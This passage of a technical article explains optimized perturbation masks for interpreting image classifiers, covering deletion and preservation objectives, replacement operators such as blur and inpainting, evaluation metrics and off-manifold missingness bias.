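# Optimized Perturbation Masks for Explaining Neural Networks

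## What an optimized mask is and what it is meant to show

An optimized perturbation mask is a map of an input that helps explain a single prediction of a neural network by marking which parts to keep and which to remove. A search procedure looks for a small part of the input that either destroys the prediction when removed or preserves it when everything else is removed. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take an image and return a number for each category on a fixed list, but researchers have also applied the method to time series and text. It is a form of feature attribution, a family of methods that assign each part of an input a share of the responsibility for the output.

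In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the probability that their network gave to the class "pomeranian" at each position. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

That finding applies only to one network, one picture and one class, and the same is true of any optimized mask. It also describes the classifier, not the dog. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, warn that a heat map of this kind need not follow the outline of the object or match human intuition. The evidence for a class may lie in the object's surroundings or in something missing. For example, the absence of strokes on the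 left helps distinguish a handwritten 3 from an 8.

The same datasets and networks recur in most experiments. The datasets are ImageNet (photographs labelled with one of 1,000 classes) and PASCAL VOC and COCO (everyday scenes with the objects marked). The networks are the convolutional networks GoogLeNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, which pass small learned filters over the image, and vision transformers, which process it as a sequence of patches.

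### Score, mask and perturbed input

Call the image $x_0$ and the network $f$. For each class $c$ the last layer of the network computes an unbounded number $S_c$, the logit. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The score $f_c(x)$ is either the logit or the probability, depending on which one the explanation is about. The choice matters because the probability of one class depends on the logits of all the others. Suppose the logits are 4 for Pomeranian, 3 for tennis ball and 0 for a third class, which gives Pomeranian a probability of about 0.72. If an edit raises only the tennis-ball logit, to 5, the Pomeranian probability falls to about 0.27, even though the edit removed no evidence for the dog.

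*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generated images typical of a class by maximizing the class's logit, because an optimizer can raise the softmax probability merely by lowering the other classes' logits. Papers on masks have used both quantities. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), which set the pattern for optimized masks, minimizes GoogLeNet's softmax probability. Its successor, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), uses the logit.

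A mask $m$ is an array of values from 0 to 1, one for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, a value of 0 removes it, and values in between fade it. Since a network of this kind needs a full image as input, something has to fill the gap. Writing $r$ for the replacement content and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the perturbed input is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x_0 + (1 - m) \odot r$$

The perturbation operator is the rule that sets what replaces the removed parts of the image. It may insert a flat colour, noise or a blurred copy of the image.

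The direction of the mask can differ in the original papers. Fong and Vedaldi's formulas for flat colour and noise follow the convention above, but their printed formula for blur multiplies the blur width by $m$, so a value of 1 would blur a pixel the most. Their figures show $1 - m$, which makes the deleted evidence appear bright. From here on, a mask value of 1 always means that the pixel is kept.

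### Why the plain gradient does not answer the question

A saliency map gives every pixel one value for its importance and is usually displayed as a heat map. The oldest version for deep networks uses the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each colour value, then kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel. This needs only one backward pass through the network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines the saliency map in much the same way.

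A gradient saliency map can highlight a pixel that adds nothing to the score, even for a linear classifier, $f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gradient is $w$ for every image. Suppose two pixels have weights 3 and 1. An image with pixel values (0, 5) and one with (5, 0) both get the saliency map (3, 1). The map ranks the first pixel higher in both images, although in the first image that pixel is black and contributes 0 to the score.

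Simonyan and colleagues had used the same linear model to motivate their method, writing that the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. Fong and Vedaldi used the example to object that a map which never changes with the picture cannot show what matters in a particular picture. Their objection is stronger here because the weights describe the classifier, while the question is about one prediction.

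Differentiating the score with respect to the mask instead of the pixels fixes the linear case. If removing a pixel means setting it to zero, the derivative at the full image, where every mask value is 1, is $\nabla f(x_0) \odot x_0$. For the linear classifier this equals $w \odot x_0$, which gives (0, 5) for the first image and (15, 0) for the second. Each entry is exactly the amount by which the score falls when that pixel is set to zero.

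Deep networks are not linear, so their gradients do vary from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi argue that this only reduces the problem, and they blame what remains of it for the diffuse look of gradient maps, which often highlight places with no obvious content. Samek and colleagues point out that a gradient shows which changes would make an image more or less car-like, whereas an explanation should show what in the existing image is evidence for a car. Their measurements offer some support. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, deleting regions in the order of the gradient map lowered the score less than deleting them in random order. The network was trained on a different collection, MIT Places, and on test images from that collection the gradient order did beat the random one, at least for the early deletions.

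### Searching over masks

Two earlier methods had already tested real edits to the input. One is the sliding square, whose size the user has to choose. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried six widths from 10 to 90 pixels and judged 35 a good trade-off between sharp and smooth results. The other is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It greys out random subsets of superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), records the scores, and fits a simple linear model to them. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network this way took about ten minutes.

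Neither occlusion nor LIME works well when parts of the image act together. Suppose a photograph shows two Pomeranians, either of which is enough for the label. Covering one dog with a square barely changes the score, because the other dog is still visible, so the occlusion map is nearly blank. LIME's random samples will sometimes remove both dogs, but its linear model gives each patch a single weight, so it cannot represent the fact that either dog is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

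Fong and Vedaldi replaced the fixed set of trials with a search over all regions at once. They used gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks: work out how a loss changes with each adjustable number, shift every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. In training, the adjustable numbers are the network's weights. In the mask search the weights stay fixed and the mask values move. The steps are:

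1. Choose a starting mask. Fong and Vedaldi blur a disc at the centre of the image, the smallest one that achieves 99% of the drop in score that blurring the whole image would cause.
2. Build the perturbed input from the mask and run the network on it to get the score.
3. Combine the score with penalties on the size and roughness of the mask to form the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask, and adjust every mask value a little, staying between 0 and 1.
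5. Return to step 2. Fong and Vedaldi do this 300 times.

Step 4 shows how the search relates to the saliency map. For a replacement $r$ that does not itself depend on the mask, the chain rule gives, at pixel $u$ with colour channels $k$,

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial m(u)} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial \tilde{x}_k(u)}\,\bigl(x_{0,k}(u) - r_k(u)\bigr)$$

The first factor is the input gradient at the edited image. The second is how much removal would change the pixel. If a pixel already matches its replacement, the product is zero, however large the gradient. The edited image changes at every step, so the search uses gradients from a whole path of images, while the saliency map uses only the gradient at the starting point. Once the first of the two Pomeranians has faded, the gradient at the second becomes large.

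For GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi optimize a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold to cover the image, so the search adjusts 784 numbers. They compare their 300 optimization steps with 5,000 samples for LIME. The difference in computation is somewhat smaller than the ratio of these counts, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network while a LIME sample needs only a forward pass, but it is still large. A gradient saliency map takes much less computation than either. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, list the hundreds of passes per explanation as a remaining drawback of the mask method, and point to a faster variant in which a second network learns to predict the mask in one pass.

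Gradient descent is a local search, so it stops at a mask that small adjustments cannot improve, which may not be the best one. A more serious problem is that the search has so few constraints that it can also find patterns that disrupt the network without removing any evidence. The penalties in step 3 are largely meant to prevent this.

### What a finished mask claims

A finished mask gives a prediction that anyone with access to the network can test, namely that editing the image in a particular way will have a particular effect on the score. Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts the network's response, so an explanation's error can be measured. Fong and colleagues contrast this with most saliency maps, which start without a definition of importance and are validated afterwards, when someone finds that the bright areas coincide with objects or affect the score.

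In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a picture of a truck, a competing heat map from a method called contrastive excitation backprop highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck's softmax score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box that they drew from their own mask cut the score heavily. In a second example, for the class "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the score. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked through. The mask revealed the classifier's reliance on spoons, which its accuracy figures would not.

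The claim depends on what "removed" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, using the running example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the two inputs share the credit equally. With a reference of (1, 0), the second input gets all of the credit, because the first never changes. Both answers are correct for their reference. Similarly, a mask holds for the perturbation operator used to optimize it, and whether it holds for others has to be tested.

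### Two ways of grading a map

Researchers who compare explanation methods rely heavily on two kinds of score. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of them, the pointing game. The tester names an object category that is present in the image and finds the highest point of the map for that category. The point counts as a hit if it lands on a labelled object of the category or within 15 pixels of one. Accuracy is the fraction of hits in each category, averaged over categories. A deletion mask $m$ is zero on the evidence, so the tester uses $1 - m$ as the map.

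Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on the VOC 2007 test set, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. On COCO it scores 27.7%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on a difficult subset of images, in which the target fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. On this subset, pointing at the centre scores 42.6% for VOC and 19.4% for COCO.

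Fong and Vedaldi's masks did poorly at the pointing game. On about 20,000 COCO images they scored 37.5%, against 27.9% for the centre, 44.5% for the sliding occluder and 51.0% for contrastive excitation backprop. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected the masks to be competitive, and they observed that their penalties kept masks from forming on very small objects. The result is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems, because the pointing game measures agreement with human labels. If a network really does identify chocolate sauce by the spoon, a correct map of that network will be scored as a miss.

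Degradation curves use the network's own output as the judge. Samek and colleagues rank small regions of the image by the map's values, then destroy them one after another, most relevant first, and record the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score collapse early. Their summary number is the area over the curve, the average drop in score over the steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\bigl(x^{(0)}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr) \right\rangle$$

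Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. A score that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3 gives (0 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.33. A slower fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.7 gives 0.1. In their experiments, each removal filled a 9 by 9 pixel square with random values, and 100 removals altered 15.7% of the image. They ran the procedure ten times on each of 5,040 images per dataset to average out the randomness.

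The tester can also remove the least relevant regions first. If the map is good, the score should then stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area over the curve is a bad sign.

Degradation curves avoid the spoon problem because they use no human labels, but they favor optimized masks over gradient maps. The test deletes parts of the image and measures the change in score, and the mask search does much the same thing. The random squares also produce images unlike any photograph in the training set, so a fall in the score may partly reflect how unusual these images are.

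## Deleting evidence or preserving it: the objectives and how they differ

Fong and Vedaldi called the search for a region whose removal destroys the prediction the deletion game, and the search for a region that preserves it the preservation game. Without the smoothness penalty, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{del}}(m) = \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(m)\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{pres}}(m) = \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(m)\bigr)$$

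Here $\tilde{x}(m)$ is the perturbed input that the mask $m$ produces. The double bars add up the values inside them, so $\lVert 1-m \rVert_1$ is the amount of the image the mask removes and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the amount it keeps. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty per pixel. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it lowers a score with a plus sign in front and raises one with a minus sign.

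Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, combined the two games into a hybrid. The search looks for one region that keeps the score high when everything else is gone and makes it collapse when the region itself is gone. With an area penalty added to the short form that Fong and colleagues give, the loss is

$$L_{\text{hyb}}(m) = \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(m)\bigr) + f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(1-m)\bigr)$$

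Each loss supports a different claim about the network. A successful preservation mask shows that the kept region is enough for the prediction, but the rest of the image may contain equally good evidence. A successful deletion mask shows that the prediction fails without the removed region. It does not show that every part of that region is necessary, or that the region is enough on its own.

### A worked example with two patches

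The objectives can give different results even for an image with only two informative patches. Let $a$ and $b$ be the mask values of the patches, with a penalty of 0.1 for each patch. The score for the earlier photograph of two Pomeranians is then $a + b - ab$, which equals 1 if at least one patch stays and 0 if both are removed. If a network instead uses the label "dogsled" only when a dog and a sled appear together, the score is $ab$, which equals 1 only if both patches stay.

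The table gives the loss for each number of selected patches. Selecting a patch means keeping it in the preservation game and removing it in the deletion game. The hybrid loss uses two copies of the image, keeping the selected patches in one and removing them from the other.

| Evidence | Objective | None selected | One selected | Both selected | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch suffices | Preservation | 0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | One |
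| Either patch suffices | Deletion | 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | Both |
| Either patch suffices | Hybrid | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | Both |
| Both patches needed | Preservation | 0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | Both |
| Both patches needed | Deletion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | One |
| Both patches needed | Hybrid | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | Both |

In the image of the two Pomeranians, the preservation mask keeps only one dog, and the loss favours neither. The deletion mask removes both dogs, so it shows more completely where the evidence lies. In the dogsled image, the preservation mask is the more complete one because it has to keep both the dog and the sled. The deletion mask removes only one of them, and either choice is equally good.

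Minimizing the hybrid loss selects both patches in both cases, with the same value of −0.8. This avoids the arbitrary choice, but a hybrid mask alone cannot show whether either patch is enough on its own or both are needed. Comparing a preservation mask with a deletion mask can distinguish the two cases. If the preservation mask is much smaller, the image probably contains redundant evidence.

When evidence is redundant, gradient descent can fail to find a deletion mask with a low loss. The derivative of $a + b - ab$ with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, and with respect to $b$ it is $1 - a$. On the intact image $a = b = 1$, so both derivatives are zero. Only the area penalty has a nonzero gradient, and it pushes the mask values up towards 1, where they already are. The search stops immediately with a loss of 1, although removing both dogs would reduce the loss to 0.2.

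The barrier in this example is low. Fading both dogs by the same amount $\delta$ gives a loss of $1 + 0.2\delta - \delta^2$, which rises until $\delta$ reaches 0.1 and then falls, so a search that starts with both dogs faded by more than 0.1 will remove them. Fong and Vedaldi's starting disc avoids the barrier because it has to cover both dogs to lower the score by the required amount. I-GOS, a method from *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), reduces the problem by also minimizing the score on blends of the original image and its replacement.

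Preservation starting from the intact image does not stall here. If the mask values for the two dogs stay exactly equal, both settle at 0.9, with a loss of −0.81. Any small difference between them, which in practice might come from random jitter in the optimization, grows until the mask keeps one dog entirely and drops the other. In the dogsled case, a preservation search that starts from a blank image can also stall, because restoring a little of one patch has no effect while the other is missing.

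### Smallest sufficient and smallest destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal called the region found by the preservation search the smallest sufficient region, and the region found by the deletion search the smallest destroying region. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) treats finding each region as an optimization problem, and both problems need reference values for the replaced pixels.

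Their example is a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region is tiny and contains parts of one seal's face with whiskers. Dabkowski and Gal remark that even a person would struggle to recognize the animal from it, yet the classifier is more than 90% confident. The smallest destroying region is much larger, since it has to take out all the evidence for seals. They concluded that an informative map should do well on both counts, and wrote the loss

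$$L(m) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(m) - \log f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(m)\bigr) + \lambda_3 f_c\bigl(\tilde{x}(1-m)\bigr)^{\lambda_4}$$

TV is the smoothness penalty, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and AV is the average mask value. The score $f_c$ is the softmax probability. The logarithm makes the loss steep when the kept region gives a very low probability, which strongly pushes the search towards a mask that keeps some recognizable evidence. The exponent $\lambda_4$, set to 0.3 for ImageNet, similarly steepens the removal term at low probabilities. At a probability of 0.01, the slope of $f^{0.3}$ is about 7.5, compared with 1 for $f$ itself, so the search keeps removing evidence even when the probability is already small.

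Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet photographs to output a mask that minimizes the loss, instead of running a separate search for every image. During training, they gave it a false class label 30% of the time and in those cases penalized only the area of its mask. Without that step, the network masked the most prominent object regardless of the requested class. Once trained, it processes more than a hundred images per second. Because its masks are not optimized for each image individually, they also depend on what the network learned from other images.

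### Probability or logit

The choice between the softmax probability and the logit changes what counts as evidence in both games. Suppose that removing the tennis ball from the earlier example lowers the ball's logit to 0 and leaves the Pomeranian logit unchanged. The Pomeranian probability then rises from 0.72 to about 0.96. In a preservation search on the probability, removing the ball therefore both raises the score and saves area, whereas in a search on the logit it only saves area. A deletion search on the probability will tend to leave the ball in place, because removing it raises the probability that the search is meant to lower.

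The probability also flattens out near its limits. Its derivative with respect to the class's own logit is $P_c(1 - P_c)$, which is about 0.2 at a probability of 0.72 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. A deletion search that starts from a confidently classified image may therefore begin with a very small gradient, even if all the evidence lies in one place. The logit has no such ceiling, so it responds to small losses of evidence from the start.

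A logit can also rise above its original value. Using the preservation objective, Fong and colleagues plotted the logit for a porcupine photograph as the area of the mask grew. Keeping roughly the best 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it, which suggests that parts of the background lowered the score. When they instead removed the chosen region, removing about 20% of the image brought the score down to roughly that of a fully blurred image. For this photograph, the region chosen for preservation worked nearly as well for deletion.

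### Separate masks for deletion and preservation

Other photographs behave more like the two Pomeranians. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review of its own work, an Oregon State University group describes a picture of a school bus in which a small patch was enough for the classification, but removing that patch left the network just as confident. To see how often this happens, the group searched 5,000 ImageNet images for groups of cells on a 7 by 7 grid that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one such group, even when two groups could share at most one cell. For these images, a single preservation mask shows only one of several sufficient regions. Some discrete search methods collect disjoint sufficient subsets instead.

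The group also tested whether this matters to people who rely on a map, by asking participants to predict the network's response to partly covered images that had several sufficient regions. Heat maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS did not significantly improve predictions compared with no explanation. A diagram of several sufficient regions raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%, although participants took about 70% longer.

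The group's earlier method, I-GOS, optimized deletion alone. Its masks lowered the score by breaking up important features without covering them completely, so the network was often not confident when it saw only the selected part. *iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2020) therefore optimized two masks together, one for deletion and one for preservation, and linked them through their product. A single mask for both tasks did worse. One reason, suggested by the two-patch example, may be that redundant evidence calls for a large deletion region and a small preservation region, so a single mask has to compromise.

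The Oregon State group evaluated iGOS++ with two curves. The deletion metric is the area under a degradation curve, so lower is better. The insertion metric starts from a baseline image, such as a blurred copy, and restores pixels in the same order that deletion removes them, so higher is better. Compared with I-GOS and older heat maps, iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% for 7 by 7 masks, and from 59% to 72% for 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 masks. These gains are unsurprising, because the added preservation term optimizes something very close to the insertion metric.

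Preservation also exposed a defect in a medical classifier. The researchers applied iGOS++ to a network they had trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19, and some maps highlighted characters printed on the image. When they gave the network only the character and a blurred chest, it still predicted COVID-19. This showed that those inputs were sufficient for the prediction, which a deletion mask alone would not have established. After they removed the characters from the data, the classifier generalized significantly better.

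### Three tests of deletion masks

Fong and Vedaldi used the deletion game in most of their experiments. To check that their masks were small as well as effective, they compared them with other saliency maps. For each map, they fitted the tightest box around the values above a threshold, blurred the image inside the box and measured the softmax probability. They repeated this for thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then found the smallest boxes that achieved 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of the drop in probability caused by blurring the whole image. Averaged over images, their masks gave the smallest boxes at all four levels.

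The box is a useful precaution because it discards any fine pattern inside the mask that might have disturbed the network. The comparison still favours the optimized masks, because the test uses the same blur and network, GoogLeNet, that were used to optimize them.

The claim that a classifier relies on a region is easily confused with the claim that the region is sufficient. Fong and Vedaldi describe the spoon in the chocolate-sauce image, the face of a Pekinese and the upper half of a truck as minimally sufficient parts. But they found these regions by deletion, which shows only that the classifier relies on them. To show that the spoon is sufficient, they would have had to keep it and blur everything else.

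Their third test examined an impression that animals' faces mattered more than their feet. They took 3,558 ImageNet images from 76 animal classes, in which earlier researchers had marked the positions of eyes and feet. They required at least ten images per class, each with at least one visible eye and foot. They averaged the mask in a 5-by-5-pixel window around each marked point. In all 76 classes the average was lower at the eyes than at the feet, so the deletion search had removed more of the image around the eyes.

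The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison, and each ratio comes from fewer than 30 images. Each value of the coarse mask also covers 8 by 8 pixels before smoothing, so the test's 5 by 5 windows cannot separate an eye from the skin around it. The result supports the original impression about faces, but not a claim about eyes in particular.

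### Sufficient evidence and sensitive evidence

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, returned to pure preservation with a method called SEAMS. They argue that most saliency methods, like the plain gradient, mainly measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the pixels. The output can be sensitive to a pixel even when the same information appears elsewhere in the image, so a map of sensitive pixels does not show which pixels would be enough to preserve the output.

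SEAMS changes the usual preservation loss in one important way. Instead of pushing the score as high as possible, the search tries to match an output that the researchers compute once from the original image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert g\bigl(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})\bigr) - g(x_0) \bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda_\alpha \alpha$$

The function $g$ is the output to preserve, $\mathcal{A}$ applies random crops, rotations and colour changes to the masked image, and $\alpha$ is an adjustable limit on how much the mask can keep. The loss penalizes any departure from the original output, including an increase in the network's confidence. The output can be a class probability, a vector summarizing the whole image, or a set of vectors for its separate patches. The removed area contains a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

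SEAMS masks usually preserved the model's prediction better than those of other methods. In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the 10% of pixels that each map ranked highest and filled in the rest from neighbouring pixels, with some noise. With SEAMS masks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 still gave the original class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for DAVE (a recent gradient-based method), 42.8% for iGOS++ and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. The test measures sufficiency, so it suits SEAMS, which optimizes sufficiency, but iGOS++ and extremal perturbations also have a preservation objective and did much worse.

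Running longer did not help on this measure. On a subset of 100 images, 50 optimization steps gave 79.6% and took about 5 seconds per image, while 500 steps gave 73.1% and took about 49 seconds. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, and a sparser mask ranks fewer pixels. A test that always keeps 10% of pixels then has to include some that the mask has hardly ordered.

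When an image contains redundant evidence, repeated runs can produce different masks. For the class probability on the smaller transformer ViT-S/16, masks from five random starts had an average overlap of 0.617, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area after thresholding the masks at 0.5. The correlation between them was 0.84. Between this transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, the overlap was only 0.127 and the correlation 0.27. The masks therefore depend far more on the network than on the random start, as an explanation of a network should. But the overlap between random starts is still well below 1, so a single run finds one sufficient region, and there may be others.

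In pictures with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, SEAMS tends to select one or a few of them and leave out the rest, while sensitivity maps such as DAVE's highlight all of them. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour for a sufficiency method, not a limitation. They are right if the question is how little the network needs, but the same mask would mislead a reader who wants to know everything the network could have used.

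They also tried to measure the difference between sufficient and sensitive pixels directly. For 100 correctly classified images, an attacker tried to change the prediction by making small changes to only the top 5% of pixels in each map. On ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of images with SEAMS pixels and on 90.1% to 98.8% with pixels from five other methods. On a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, SEAMS tied with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, at 56.5%. Sufficient pixels thus appear somewhat harder to exploit than sensitive ones, though not in the comparison with SmoothGrad on DeiT-III-B/16.

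Mask size can also understate how much information the network receives. On ten images, the masks that preserved the class probability of ViT-S/16 had an average budget of only 1.7% of the image, and the network still gave the class a probability of 0.934 when a blurred copy filled the rest. Blur removes detail but leaves the broad layout and colours of the scene, so the network had more information than the 1.7% alone provided. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe a SEAMS mask as sufficient only in combination with the content that surrounds it.

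## What replaces the deleted part: constants, noise, blur and generated content

Fong and Vedaldi wanted a perturbation operator whose edits look like something a camera could have recorded. They could not photograph each scene again without the object, so they used a constant colour, random noise and blur instead.

Constant and noise replacement both use the mixture $\tilde{x} = m \odot x_0 + (1-m) \odot r$. For a constant, $r$ is an average colour $\mu$ at every pixel. Setting $\mu$ to black gives the fade-to-black operator, $\tilde{x} = m \odot x_0$. A constant described as "zero" is not always black. Most networks receive images after a step that subtracts the average colour, so a zero inserted after that step produces grey. For noise, $r(u) = \eta(u)$, a Gaussian random value drawn separately for each pixel $u$.

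Blur works differently, because the mask controls a width instead of a mixture. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

$$\tilde{x}(u) = \frac{\sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(u-v)\,x_0(v)}{\sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(u-v)}, \qquad g_\sigma(d) = e^{-\lVert d\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \sigma_{\max}\,(1-m(u))$$

As the mask value falls from 1 to 0, the blur width $\sigma(u)$ grows from zero, which leaves the pixel unchanged, to $\sigma_{\max}$, which Fong and Vedaldi set to 10 pixels. Fong and colleagues gave this form in 2019; the 2017 formula reverses the mask.

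Some later papers blend the sharp image with one fully blurred copy instead of varying the blur width with the mask value. The two methods give the same result at mask values of 0 and 1. At 0.5, the blend keeps every sharp edge at half its contrast, while variable-width blur smooths the fine edges away.

Blurring each pixel by its own width is slow, and the widths change with the mask at every step of the search. Fong and colleagues therefore blur the whole image in advance at $L+1$ evenly spaced widths from 0 to $\sigma_{\max}$ and call the resulting stack a perturbation pyramid. To apply a mask, they look up each pixel at depth $L(1-m(u))$ in the stack and interpolate between the two nearest copies. With $\sigma_{\max} = 10$ and $L = 10$, a mask value of 0.75 gives a blur width of 2.5, so the pixel takes the average of its values in the copies with widths 2 and 3. The difference between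 those two copies, multiplied by $L$, is the rate at which the pixel changes with the mask, so computing the gradient for the search takes almost no extra work.

### What the simple operators leave behind

A row of seven pixels has values 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The three black pixels are the object. A toy classifier's score is the average of the four outer pixels minus the average of the middle three, so it starts at 1. The mask removes only the object pixels. In this example, blur replaces each of them with the plain average of itself and its two neighbours.

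| Replacement | Middle three pixels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fade to black | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Constant grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise around grey | 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Blur | 0.33, 0, 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Colour of the background | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Fading to black doesn't change a black object, so the mask gradient at its pixels is zero and a deletion search gets no signal to select them. A preservation search can leave the object out of the mask to save area, and the network still receives the object in full. Grey halves the contrast but keeps the outline. Noise does the same and adds jumps between neighbouring pixels that were not in the original row. Blur leaves the centre of the object black because the averaging window is narrower than the object. Only the background colour removes the object completely, which works here because the background is uniform.

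Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested how well different removal methods hide an object from a classifier. They used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then removed it in four ways: by blurring it, or by filling the outline with grey, noise or the output of an inpainter, a generative network trained to complete images with missing regions. The classifier Inception-v3 correctly labeled 92.3% of the original photographs. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with noise. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the background, since a bird's habitat is evidence for its species.

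Blur did worst, and enlarging the mask does not solve the problem. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs in their entirety, with a blur width of 10, the classifier ResNet-50 still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32, compared with a chance level of 0.001.

Flat colours fail in a different way. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules for choosing the fill colour in LIME, including black, the average colour of the patch itself and the average of its neighbours. On a photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the patch containing the band-aid first under any of the eight rules. They attribute such failures to fills that resemble the original colour and to patches whose outline reveals their content.

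### The reaction to an unfamiliar picture

Noise gave the lowest accuracy in the bird experiment, yet the shape of the bird was still visible. The network may have failed on those pictures because they looked strange, not because the evidence for the bird was gone. To separate the two effects, let $x'$ be a natural photograph of the same scene without the removed content. The drop in score is then

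$$f_c(x_0) - f_c(\tilde{x}) = \bigl[f_c(x_0) - f_c(x')\bigr] + \bigl[f_c(x') - f_c(\tilde{x})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the loss of evidence, which the mask is supposed to measure. The second is the network's reaction to the edit itself. The photograph $x'$ is unavailable, so an experiment can measure only the sum of the two. This is the off-manifold problem. The edited image is unlike anything in the training data, so training does little to constrain the network's response to it.

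In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, the grey fill itself changed the prediction more than any plausible loss of evidence could. ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered it to 0.391, while greying out patches of the background, with the car still present, lowered it to 0.003. They also slid a grey 53-pixel square over 1,000 images and measured only the positions outside the object's bounding box. The class probability changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when an inpainter filled the square, so part of the 0.09 must be a reaction to the grey fill.

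The errors also cluster in a few classes. Agarwal and Nguyen collected the 100,000 greyed-out images that LIME generated while explaining 200 photographs. The network assigned about 20.5% of them to three of the 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). When the patches were inpainted instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this effect systematically and named it missingness bias. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches one by one from 10,000 ImageNet images, in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they used no replacement. A transformer converts each patch into a token, a vector that also records the patch's position, and it can process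 any number of tokens, so they left out the tokens of the removed patches.

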